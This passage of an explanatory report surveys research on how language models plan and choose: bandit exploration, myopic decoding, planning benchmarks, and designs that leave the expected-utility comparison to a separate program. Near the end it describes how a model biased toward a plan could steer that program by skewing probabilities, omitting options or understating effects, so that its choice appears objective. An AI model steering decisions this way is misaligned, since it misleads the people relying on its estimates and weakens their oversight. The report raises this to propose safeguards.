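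Frydenlund argues that the task is hard because it is so minimal. He trained small transformers from scratch on graphs with two to five arms, and confirmed that they failed on the original task even with only nine nodes. Several small changes made it learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the true nodes in the path during training;
- asking for the path to a random node on the arm instead of always to its end;
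- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars.

All of these give the model easier versions of the same search. If the target is only one link beyond the first node, for example, the model needs to work back only one link. It can learn to do this, then learn to work back two links, and so on. The original task always requires the full search, so the model has no easier cases to learn from.

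Models learned the task when asked for a random node, even though the lookup was still available, so the shortcut alone cannot explain the failure. Another experiment suggests that choosing an arm was not the hard part. Before writing the path, the models had to list each arm's first and last nodes together, which requires following links but not choosing an arm. Models learned the task in only 4 of 80 training runs, and they typically failed to match the two ends of an arm.

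None of the changes kept working as the arms became longer and more numerous, and Frydenlund notes that other researchers had similar trouble with more general graphs. The reply therefore refutes the claim that standard training cannot teach the task, but does not show that it teaches search well at larger scales.

The original failure came from how the models were trained. Producing one token at a time does not make it inevitable, because a model that gave a probability of 1 to each correct node in turn would always write the correct path. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a standard transformer can represent this solution. The failure also occurs at the first decision, before the model has written anything wrong, so it differs from errors that accumulate over a long calculation.

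The order in which the arm is written affects the difficulty. Models easily learned to write it in reverse, from the target back to the start, because each node then follows from the one before. A model with room for written reasoning could write the arm in reverse first, then copy it out forwards. It would still produce one token at a time, but it would work out the answer before making the hard choice.

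### Looking ahead while decoding

Decoding can be short-sighted even when the token probabilities are enough to find a better text. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to starting with X and 0.4 to starting with Y. The most likely continuation has probability 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding starts with X because X is more likely, and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but the most likely text starting with Y has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, call this difference, here 0.06, the "myopic gap".

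In tests of Llama3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of mathematics problems, a solution counted as myopic if the gap was above 0.01.

| Problems | Myopic among wrong answers | Myopic among right answers | Myopic overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76.5% | 57.3% | 62.8% |
| MATH (harder problems) | 61.8% | 52.7% | 59.1% |

Short-sighted decoding was more common in wrong answers, but 65% of the short-sighted solutions on GSM8K were still correct, compared with 82% of the others. Some of that difference may arise because harder questions cause both larger gaps and more errors.

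Ma and colleagues also found that on GSM8K, a model's own score for its first wrong step was about as good as its scores for correct steps, and the scores became clearly worse only a few steps later. By then the model had already built on the mistake, and an agent acting in the world may be unable to undo it.

Their remedy, Predictive-Decoding, adapts a method from control engineering. The system samples several continuations, typically up to six steps long. It draws one at random, favouring those to which the model gives a high probability, and keeps only its first step. It then repeats the process from the new position.

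| Model and task | Ordinary decoding | Predictive-Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 29.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3 70B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, simulated household tasks | 19.4% | 44.0% |

The improvement was largest on the household tasks, where a wrong action can waste many steps. It also took much more computation, with the small model using more than 20 times as much on GSM8K.

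Predictive-Decoding looks ahead for likely text, which may describe a common plan rather than a good one. If few firms in the training text send a driver to check the road, that opening can have a low probability however far ahead the system looks. But a developer can replace the model's probability with another score. When Ma and colleagues scored continuations with a separate model trained to evaluate mathematical solutions, accuracy on GSM8K reached 89.9%. With expected utility as the score, the method would come close to working backwards from the payoffs, provided the samples included the good continuations.

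### False first steps

The internal signs of planning can change as a model writes. In February 2026, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn's *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* reported two experiments on the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the first, the models guessed the heights of 60 random British adults in a row, using greedy decoding. The researchers collected 69 such sequences from each model, each with a different starting height, and tried to predict later guesses from the model's internal activity.

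The activity predicted the next few tokens well and more distant ones poorly, which looks like short-term planning. But its predictions for eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence went on. By the end, the activity explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

In the second experiment, which had a correct answer, a model saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the sequence with 64 more. It then saw only the numbers it had produced and had to continue again. The table gives the first number Llama wrote in each case, averaged over 100 runs.

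| True average | First number after the original sample | First number after its own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Llama's first numbers were mostly too low, and later numbers in the sequence moved close to the true average. Starting Llama from its own numbers usually reduced the first error, but increased it when the true average was 30 or −30 and barely changed it at −10. Qwen showed the same pattern more weakly.

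Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A prompt from outside differs from the text a model would produce itself, so the model's estimate of what the prompt calls for is less certain and depends more on its prior. As the model's own text accumulates, the estimate becomes more certain and its plan changes less. The first experiment may have a simpler explanation, because a long list of numbers produced by greedy decoding could fall into a repetitive pattern that is easy to predict.

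Neither experiment involves choosing between plans, and both use small models and lists of numbers. But they suggest a particular risk for plans, because the first step often limits all the others, and a model that answers immediately chooses that step before it has written anything to build on. Reasoning before the first step might reduce the risk, but the study did not test this.

### Right reasoning, wrong action

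Bandit problems test whether a model will give up some payoff now for information it can use later, as the firm does when it pays the driver. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. Each option has a fixed average payoff that the agent doesn't know. Regret is the total the agent loses compared with always choosing the best option.

A standard method, the upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus to options that the agent has rarely tried:

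score = average payoff so far + √(1 / number of tries)

An option that has averaged 0.6 over nine tries has a UCB score of 0.93. One that returned 0.3 on its only try has a score of 1.3, so UCB tries it again. An untried option has an infinite score, so UCB tries every option at least once.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked the open model Gemma2 27B to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 bandits for 50 steps each. In 87% of its written calculations, the option with the highest score was the right one. But even after correct calculations, it took the "greedy" option, the best of those it had already tried, 58% of the time, and the option with the highest score only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy figure as 64%.)

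By these definitions, the greedy option differs from the highest-scoring option only when the model has not yet tried the highest-scoring one. So the model repeatedly worked out that it should press a new button, then pressed a familiar one. It calculated correctly but failed to apply the decision rule, which is unusually direct evidence for the doubt about deduction.

Without the UCB instructions, the models also explored too little. With ten options and 50 steps, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65% of the options, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if it gave low rewards. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on text, where repeating a pattern is often a good prediction.

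They then used reinforcement learning to reward the two smaller models for the payoffs they earned. Regret fell for both. The smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the options. Its tendency to repeat frequent actions fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repetitions, but stayed high when there were many. Adding a reward for each untried option raised the share of options it tried from 50% to 70%. Written reasoning was essential, because a model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that used it.

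Other results in the study suggest that the models' main weakness was gathering information. Gemma2 27B did almost as well as UCB when the researchers made it try every option once at the start. Training on examples of UCB's choices, with or without written calculations, also brought the smallest model close to UCB's performance. All the models came from one family and were fairly small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

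### Other bandit tests

In a bandit benchmark from later in 2025, a small model appears to beat the standard methods. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) told models only whether each choice had earned a token, and did not allow written reasoning. In the main setting, models chose between two slot machines, one that paid out 30% of the time and one that paid out 65%, over 500 runs of 25 rounds. They report that Qwen3-4B picked the better machine 89.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling, a standard method, and 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B.

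The figures are hard to trust. Always picking the better machine would earn about 8,125 tokens in 12,500 rounds, but the paper reports a total of 11,150 for Qwen3-4B. That is exactly 89.2% of 12,500, so the total seems to be a count of good choices rather than tokens. Choosing randomly between two machines should pick the better one half the time, but the paper reports 31.8%. This is close to the 32% expected from averaging over games with two, three, four and five machines, so the baselines and Qwen3-4B may have played different games.

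*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the UCB test on Qwen2.5-7B and found that this smaller model usually failed at the calculation itself, whereas Gemma2 27B mostly failed to act on its calculations. With three options, Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and chose the right option in 41.6% of those. After training as an agent for reading research papers, it reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps and chose the right option in 50.3% of those.

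*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) separates calculating from acting in a test where a model repeatedly delegates work to one of two other agents. The model got stuck on the worse agent in 50% of runs. Giving it the UCB formula reduced this to 23.3%, and giving it scores from a calculator reduced it to zero. With those scores, the model chose almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

Reasoning models also seem better at acting on what they know. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call an external tool on tasks that require one. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than it judged wrongly but acted correctly, by a difference of 42.6 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

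*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still describes models that write correct code for solving a problem but fail to follow it when they solve the problem themselves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the layers where the network forms its action contained information about the hidden state of a game, but the network did not fully use it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports similar failures in simple grid worlds. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed it, so the written reasoning did affect the choice. The researchers' measurements do not identify what causes each failure.

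*Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the names of options also bias which ones models explore, even though the names don't reliably indicate the payoffs. In its preliminary tests, models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B.

### Formal planning problems

In formal planning, the task description lists the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to a goal, and a program can check whether it works. Classical planners are programs that search for such sequences. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward and found that even the best did not plan robustly.

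Stronger models have since caught up on one version of the problem. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; revised version includes models from 2026) tested language models without tools on 360 new tasks in eight areas, such as stacking blocks and transporting goods. The researchers also made a second version of each task by replacing all the meaningful names with random strings, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

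| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Some of the plans had several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. These models can evidently choose early steps that allow later ones to succeed. Familiarity with the areas may have helped a little, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight even under random names. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names changed.

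It solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks but only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers. The best classical planner solved 31 of the sandwich-making tasks, and LAMA solved 34 of the rover tasks. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with a limit of 30 minutes and typically finished within seconds. The language models needed far more hardware and energy.

The test accepted any plan that reached the goal, however long. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. This reliably works, but it can take many more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. That task is closer to the delivery firm's problem, because it requires comparing valid plans instead of finding any valid plan.

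### Long software tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

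Completing such tasks is good evidence that a model chooses effectively. Suppose a task involves 200 decisions, and a model completes it half the time. If any wrong decision ruined the task, and errors were independent, the model would have to get each decision right about 99.65% of the time. But many mistakes in software are reversible. A model can run its program, read the error message and try something else, so its first choices may be right considerably less often. Either way, the model chooses well enough to reach the goal, which counts against the idea that next-token predictors cannot pursue a plan over many steps.

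Success on software tasks is weaker evidence that the model deduces which plan has the highest expected utility. A software task usually has a goal to reach and no stated probabilities or payoffs, and two working solutions get the same score even if one is much better. A model can succeed by using approaches that worked in training and correcting them when they fail. The firm's Plans B and C never lose money, so both would get full marks on a test that only checked whether each day ended without a loss, although C is worth 5 points more a day on average.

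Tests in which an agent runs a business for months come closer to measuring how well it chooses plans, because they measure profit. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that a low profit does not show whether the agent misjudged the situation or judged it correctly and acted badly. Comparing the agent with an ideal player that has extra information mixes these two failures, so the ideal player should know only what the agent could know.

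In the delivery firm's case, suppose nobody can check the road. An agent correctly believes it is open with probability 0.7 and chooses Plan A, for an expected utility of 55. An ideal player who could see the road would average 82, which is 27 points more. An ideal player who could not see it would choose Plan C and average 59. So only 4 of the 27 points are lost to a bad choice, and the other 23 are the value of information that the agent never had.

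## Leaving the final comparison to a separate program

An agent that correctly put the chance of an open road at 0.7 still lost 4 points by choosing Plan A. A few lines of code would prevent that loss. The doubt about deduction suggests a design in which a language model proposes the plans and estimates the probabilities and utilities. An ordinary program then calculates each plan's expected utility and picks the plan with the highest.

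### What the code guarantees

Given the firm's probability and six utilities, the program picks Plan C every time, whatever the order or names of the plans and whether or not the dominated Plan D is included. It can compare fifty plans as easily as three. Its choice cannot contradict the stated probability, whereas models' choices often do when they apply the payoffs themselves. Anyone can also inspect the numbers afterwards to see why C won.

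But the program guarantees only an exact comparison of the numbers it receives. If the model estimates the probability at 0.76, the program picks A. If the model never proposes C, the program also picks A, because 55 is greater than 54. If the utilities measure this week's revenue and the firm cares more about keeping its customers, the program still maximises revenue. Someone also has to choose the decision rule.

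Separating the steps also lets a program ask for the probability in a conversation that doesn't mention the payoffs. This would prevent the payoffs from changing the model's beliefs, as they did in the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested. Answers from separate conversations may be inconsistent, but a program can at least check that the probabilities add up to 1.

### DeLLMa

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, built a system of this kind. The user gives it a goal, a list of actions and some background text. In one example, a Californian farmer wants to know which fruit to plant on ten acres. The system then takes four steps:

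1. The model lists factors that could affect the result, such as the climate, and a few plausible values for each. A state of the world consists of one value for every factor, so six factors with four values each give 4,096 states.
2. The model rates each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings into probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
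3. The program draws states at random from these probabilities and pairs each one with every action. The model ranks the pairs in batches by how well they serve the user's goal, and a standard statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
4. The program averages each action's utilities over the sampled states and picks the action with the highest average.

The final comparison is exact only for the states in the sample. Suppose the delivery firm's program sampled 64 possible mornings, DeLLMa's usual number per action, instead of directly using the 0.7 probability that the road is open. Plan C would come out best only if the road was open on more than 60% but less than 75% of those mornings, which would happen about three-quarters of the time.

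Scoring every plan on the same sampled mornings makes the comparison more reliable, because a sample with too many open-road mornings then raises the scores of all the plans that do well on an open road. The true gap between C and A is 4 points. The standard deviation of the measured gap is about 4.6 points with shared samples and about 9.5 with separate ones. DeLLMa shares its samples for this reason.

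Liu and colleagues tested the system on two sets of decisions. The farmer chose among up to seven fruits using a report from September 2021, and the right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. An investor chose among up to seven stocks to hold for December 2023, given two years of monthly prices. Each set had 120 problems, one for every combination of two or more options.

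With its best settings, DeLLMa was right on 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, asked directly, was right on 33.3% and 35.0%. Random guessing would be right about 30% of the time. GPT-4 also did badly, whether it was asked directly, answered by majority vote or wrote out its reasoning, and on longer lists it often did worse than chance. Its choices tended to follow the tone of the background text. In one case, it treated a high grapefruit price caused by the previous year's weather as if it would last.

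These results are weaker evidence than 240 problems might suggest. All the farming problems depend on the same seven outcomes from one year, and picking the best of the seven fruits whenever it is an option is enough to get 63 of the 120 right. The scoring also relies on hindsight, because it counts a choice as right only if it turned out best. Under that rule, a perfect maximiser of expected utility would score zero on the firm's problem, because it would choose Plan C, which never turns out best. The paper also reports the utility each choice earned, which is a fairer measure, and DeLLMa did best on the farming problems by that measure too.

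One experiment removed the model's forecasts and treated all values of each factor as equally likely. The table shows accuracy on the farming problems with a smaller sample of states.

| Model | All values equally likely | Model's own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3 | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 45.8% | 47.5% |

GPT-4's forecasts helped it solve only two more of the 120 problems, so most of its improvement over direct answers must have come from something else, probably ranking many concrete scenarios. The comparison with written reasoning does not show how much the code contributed, because the written-reasoning method also lacked the ranked scenarios. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be much smaller for current ones.

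### Other ways to divide the work

A model can also write the calculation as a program and run it. For the delivery firm, the program would take a few lines and would prevent the arithmetic errors that models make without a code tool. The model would still have to enter the right numbers and write the right formula.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder version of this by testing models' predictions about the strategy game Freeciv. Five models predicted the effects of changes to the game in three ways: by reasoning freely, by first filling in a table of intermediate states, or by writing a simulator that ran with 50 different random seeds. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, did best with the simulator, although the researchers tested it on only 30 game positions. The table also helped stronger models more than weaker ones. A model must understand how the game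 works to write a simulator, so one that doesn't may gain little from being able to run code.

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, in which a search procedure around the model builds a tree of possible actions and their results. Each action's starting value is the probability the model gives to its text. As the system tries actions in the environment, it updates these values from the rewards and stores a full distribution of returns for each action. To choose what to try next, it adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations to each action's average return, similar to the bonus in the UCB method.

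Deng and colleagues compared the methods on a choice between two stocks. Stock A always earns 0.9. Stock B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.6. PlanU learned to choose A, while DeLLMa and several other methods did poorly.

One of these was RAP, an earlier search method. It prompts the model several times to predict what would follow an action and keeps only the most common answer. B's most common outcome is worth 1, so RAP values B at 1 and ranks it above A. The search compares the two values correctly, but B's value is wrong because it leaves out the less common outcomes.

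DeLLMa's use of rankings may explain its failure. A model would rank the three outcomes, with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, in that order, but the ranking would not show that the second is much closer to the first than to the third. The statistical method estimates the size of these differences from how often the comparisons disagree, so it cannot recover them if the model ranks the outcomes the same way every time. With evenly spaced utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, B would be worth 0.6 and A 0.5, so the program would choose B.

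PlanU also did well on longer tasks. In a block-stacking problem where each move failed 20% of the time, it solved 52% of six-step tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 26% for RAP and 12% for written reasoning. But PlanU learns from trial runs, which a model that answers once does not have. The delivery firm cannot repeat tomorrow fifty times to see which plan does best, so it would need a simulator, and any errors in the simulator would affect the values.

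A third option is to have the model describe the problem and let an optimisation program solve it. In an opinion article for Bocconi University, Laura Sanità argues that language models have become good at translating a problem into variables, an objective and constraints. A solver can then compute the best solution and prove that it is optimal. The article gives no measurements, but the proof is an advantage over a model's own answer. However, it applies only to the problem as the model wrote it down. If the model omits the rule that a driver cannot work two shifts in a row, the solver may return a schedule that breaks it.

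A program can also check the model's plans and send back any that break a rule or miss the goal. Checking is easier than finding the best plan, but the checker accepts the first plan that passes, even if a better one exists.

### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

When the estimates contain errors, choosing the highest one favours plans that the model has overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose n plans are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that all n errors are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is:

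average overrating of the winner = σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The integral has these values:

| Number of plans | Overrating in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If ten plans are each worth 50 and σ is 10, the winner will appear to be worth about 65. With a hundred plans, it will appear to be worth about 75. The firm loses nothing by choosing the winner over the other plans, since they are all equally good. But if the firm could instead take a contract worth exactly 60, it will probably turn the contract down and lose 10 points.

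Considering more plans is still worthwhile when some are really better than others. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking of ten plans will appear about 22 points better than average, and on average half of that advantage will be real.

The simplest correction is to estimate the winner's value again, using information that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with ten equal plans, the new estimate would average 50. This gives a fair figure to compare with the contract, but it doesn't improve the choice among the ten. Li and colleagues did this in Freeciv by selecting a plan on some runs of the game and scoring it on others.

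Averaging several estimates of each plan also helps. Four independent estimates halve σ, so the best of the ten plans would appear to be worth about 58 instead of 65. Asking the same model four times helps less, because its answers will share some errors.

The third correction moves each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind. If true values have a standard deviation of τ around that average, the corrected value is:

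average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − average)

When all the estimates are equally reliable, this correction lowers the winner's figure without changing which plan wins, but when some are less reliable than others, the winner can change. Suppose plans are worth 50 on average and τ is 10. A novel plan has an estimate of 70 with σ = 20, and a familiar one has an estimate of 62 with σ = 5. The corrected values are 54 for the novel plan and 59.6 for the familiar one, so the familiar plan is the better choice, but a program that compares the original estimates would pick the novel one.

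### Whether better predictions lead to better actions

The design depends on the model's predictions about what each action will do. Researchers have tried to improve these predictions by training agents to predict the next message from their environment. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether the predictions are the reason such training helps.

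Three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. The first received rewards for predictions close to the real next message, the second for predictions that matched a message from an unrelated moment, and the third at random. The table shows the results when the model was given a list of allowed actions.

| Rewards | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
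|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Real next message | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Unrelated message | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on unrelated messages made the model's predictions much worse, but the model kept most of its improvement on the tasks. All three trained versions repeated themselves less often than the untrained model and considered alternative actions more often. Without the list of allowed actions, the version trained on real messages solved fewer tasks than the other two.

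So a better score on the tasks does not show that a model has learned to predict the consequences of its actions. But these models chose their actions directly, without having to use their predictions. A program that compares predicted outcomes has to use the predictions, so their accuracy should matter more there. Che and colleagues also mention an earlier study of Rubik's cubes, in which models that represented the state of the cube more accurately improved more from later reinforcement learning.

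What a model learns to predict may also matter. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (June 2026), Cai, Yang and colleagues ask a smaller model before each action what it believes about the environment and what it still needs to know. Their method then searches records of earlier attempts for relevant evidence, which a larger model uses to write an answer. The smaller model trains on these answers instead of on the next message.

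After this training and a short round of imitating successful attempts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of ALFWorld tasks. It solved 12.0% with imitation alone, and only 3.1% when it was trained to predict the next message before imitation. After reinforcement learning, the three scores were closer together, at 83.1%, 74.0% and 76.8% respectively. The answers may have helped partly because a larger model wrote them, whereas the next messages in ALFWorld were raw text. Cai and colleagues' explanation is that a decision needs particular facts more than a full prediction of what comes next. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

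The Freeciv benchmark, published in October 2026, separates ordinary forecasting from predicting what an action will change. GLM-5.3 was the best of eleven models at forecasting quantities such as a civilisation's economy, but did worse than chance at inferring civilisations' hidden personality traits. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all estimated its size so poorly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after irrelevant changes to the game as after relevant ones.

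This is a serious problem for a program that maximises expected utility, because its calculation depends on the size of each effect. Li and colleagues add that applying the same correction to every estimate could not fix the errors, since models overestimated some effects and underestimated others.

They also had four models advise an agent playing the game, and compared the advised plans with plans the agent had reviewed by itself.

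| Adviser | Forecasting | Effects of interventions | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 19.7% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 37.7% | +1.28 |

The percentages show how far each model got from a simple baseline to an estimated ceiling. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster, but its advice lowered the score. Li and colleagues suggest that inferring hidden facts and predicting effects matter more for decisions than forecasting does. Four advisers are too few to establish this, and Sol gave the most useful advice despite scoring lowest at predicting effects.

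Using the models to propose plans, and trial runs to choose among them, was simpler and had a clearer benefit. When a selection procedure could choose from the advisers' plans as well as the agent's own, the chosen plans scored 2.36 points higher on separate runs. In one game, Opus noticed that the agent had mistaken a conditional risk of losing a city for a certainty. It recommended spending the remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

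### The case for letting the model decide alone

*LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that can predict the results of actions needs no separate component to make decisions. Planning systems usually include a critic, which estimates how good each position is, but the paper describes it as optional. A model could propose actions, predict their results and judge whether each sequence completes the task. Going through every sequence would be inefficient but possible.

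Yang and colleagues also point out that an accurate prediction doesn't always lead to the right decision. For the delivery firm, a model that estimated the values of plans A, B and C as 58, 54 and 57 would never be off by more than 3, but it would choose A instead of C, the best plan. A model that estimated them as 155, 154 and 159 would be off by 100 each time but would still choose C. Yang and colleagues therefore want to test models on the decisions themselves.

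The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 31 text environments, with tasks from washing clothes to forging keys. In one test, the models predicted the outcome of a correct plan. In another, they proposed up to ten actions for the next step. When GPT-4o proposed ten, they usually included the right action, out of about 800 available. In the last test, the models planned by choosing an action, predicting the result and continuing from there. Success generally fell as the models had to plan more of the task, and varied a lot between tasks.

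This is some evidence that a model can plan without a critic, but only weak evidence about whether it can choose the best plan. The planning test allowed only one proposed action per step, so the model never had several complete plans to compare. Yang and colleagues concede that choosing among the outcomes of several proposals would require a critic. Because the first test included only correct plans, it could not detect a model that approves bad ones.

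A stronger argument for letting the model decide alone is that the best reasoning models already choose the better gamble almost every time when the payoffs are stated, and they can add up long lists of numbers. For three plans with stated utilities, a separate program would rarely change their answer. It would matter more for fifty plans, or when even a rare mistake is unacceptable.

### Costs, values and influence

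Separating the steps takes more computation. For a choice among four fruits, DeLLMa's most thorough version used ten calls to GPT-4 and about 20,600 tokens, compared with one call and about 500 tokens for a direct question. Liu and colleagues put the cost at between $0.09 and $0.37 per decision. That is little for a farmer choosing a crop, but 200 such decisions in one software task would cost between $18 and $74. If the probabilities and utilities are already known, separating the steps adds almost no computation, because the program needs only a few multiplications.

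Some values are also hard to express as numbers. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare 412 pairs of scenarios, and DeLLMa's preferences matched theirs 65% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. The people agreed with one another only 67% of the time, even though the only goal was to make money. The delivery firm might also care about treating drivers fairly, and may not know how many points that is worth. Leaving fairness out of the utilities gives it a weight of zero. The firm could instead make it a constraint, such as a limit on night shifts, and have the program pick the best plan within that limit. A model that answers in words can mention fairness without giving it a number, but then the user can't tell how much it affected the recommendation.

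The most serious objection is that a model can still determine the result through its estimates. A model biased toward Plan A could report a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.70, leave out Plan C, or understate the effect of the closed road. The program would then calculate correctly and select A, which might make the recommendation look more objective than it is. This need not be deliberate, because a model that has already selected a plan may produce estimates that support it.

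Hiding the payoffs when asking the model for probabilities makes this harder, although a capable model may guess what the question is for. The firm can set the utilities itself, get estimates from more than one source, and compare past forecasts with what happened. The program can also report how much each estimate could change before a different plan would win. For the delivery firm, an error of just over 0.05 in the model's estimate would change the plan.
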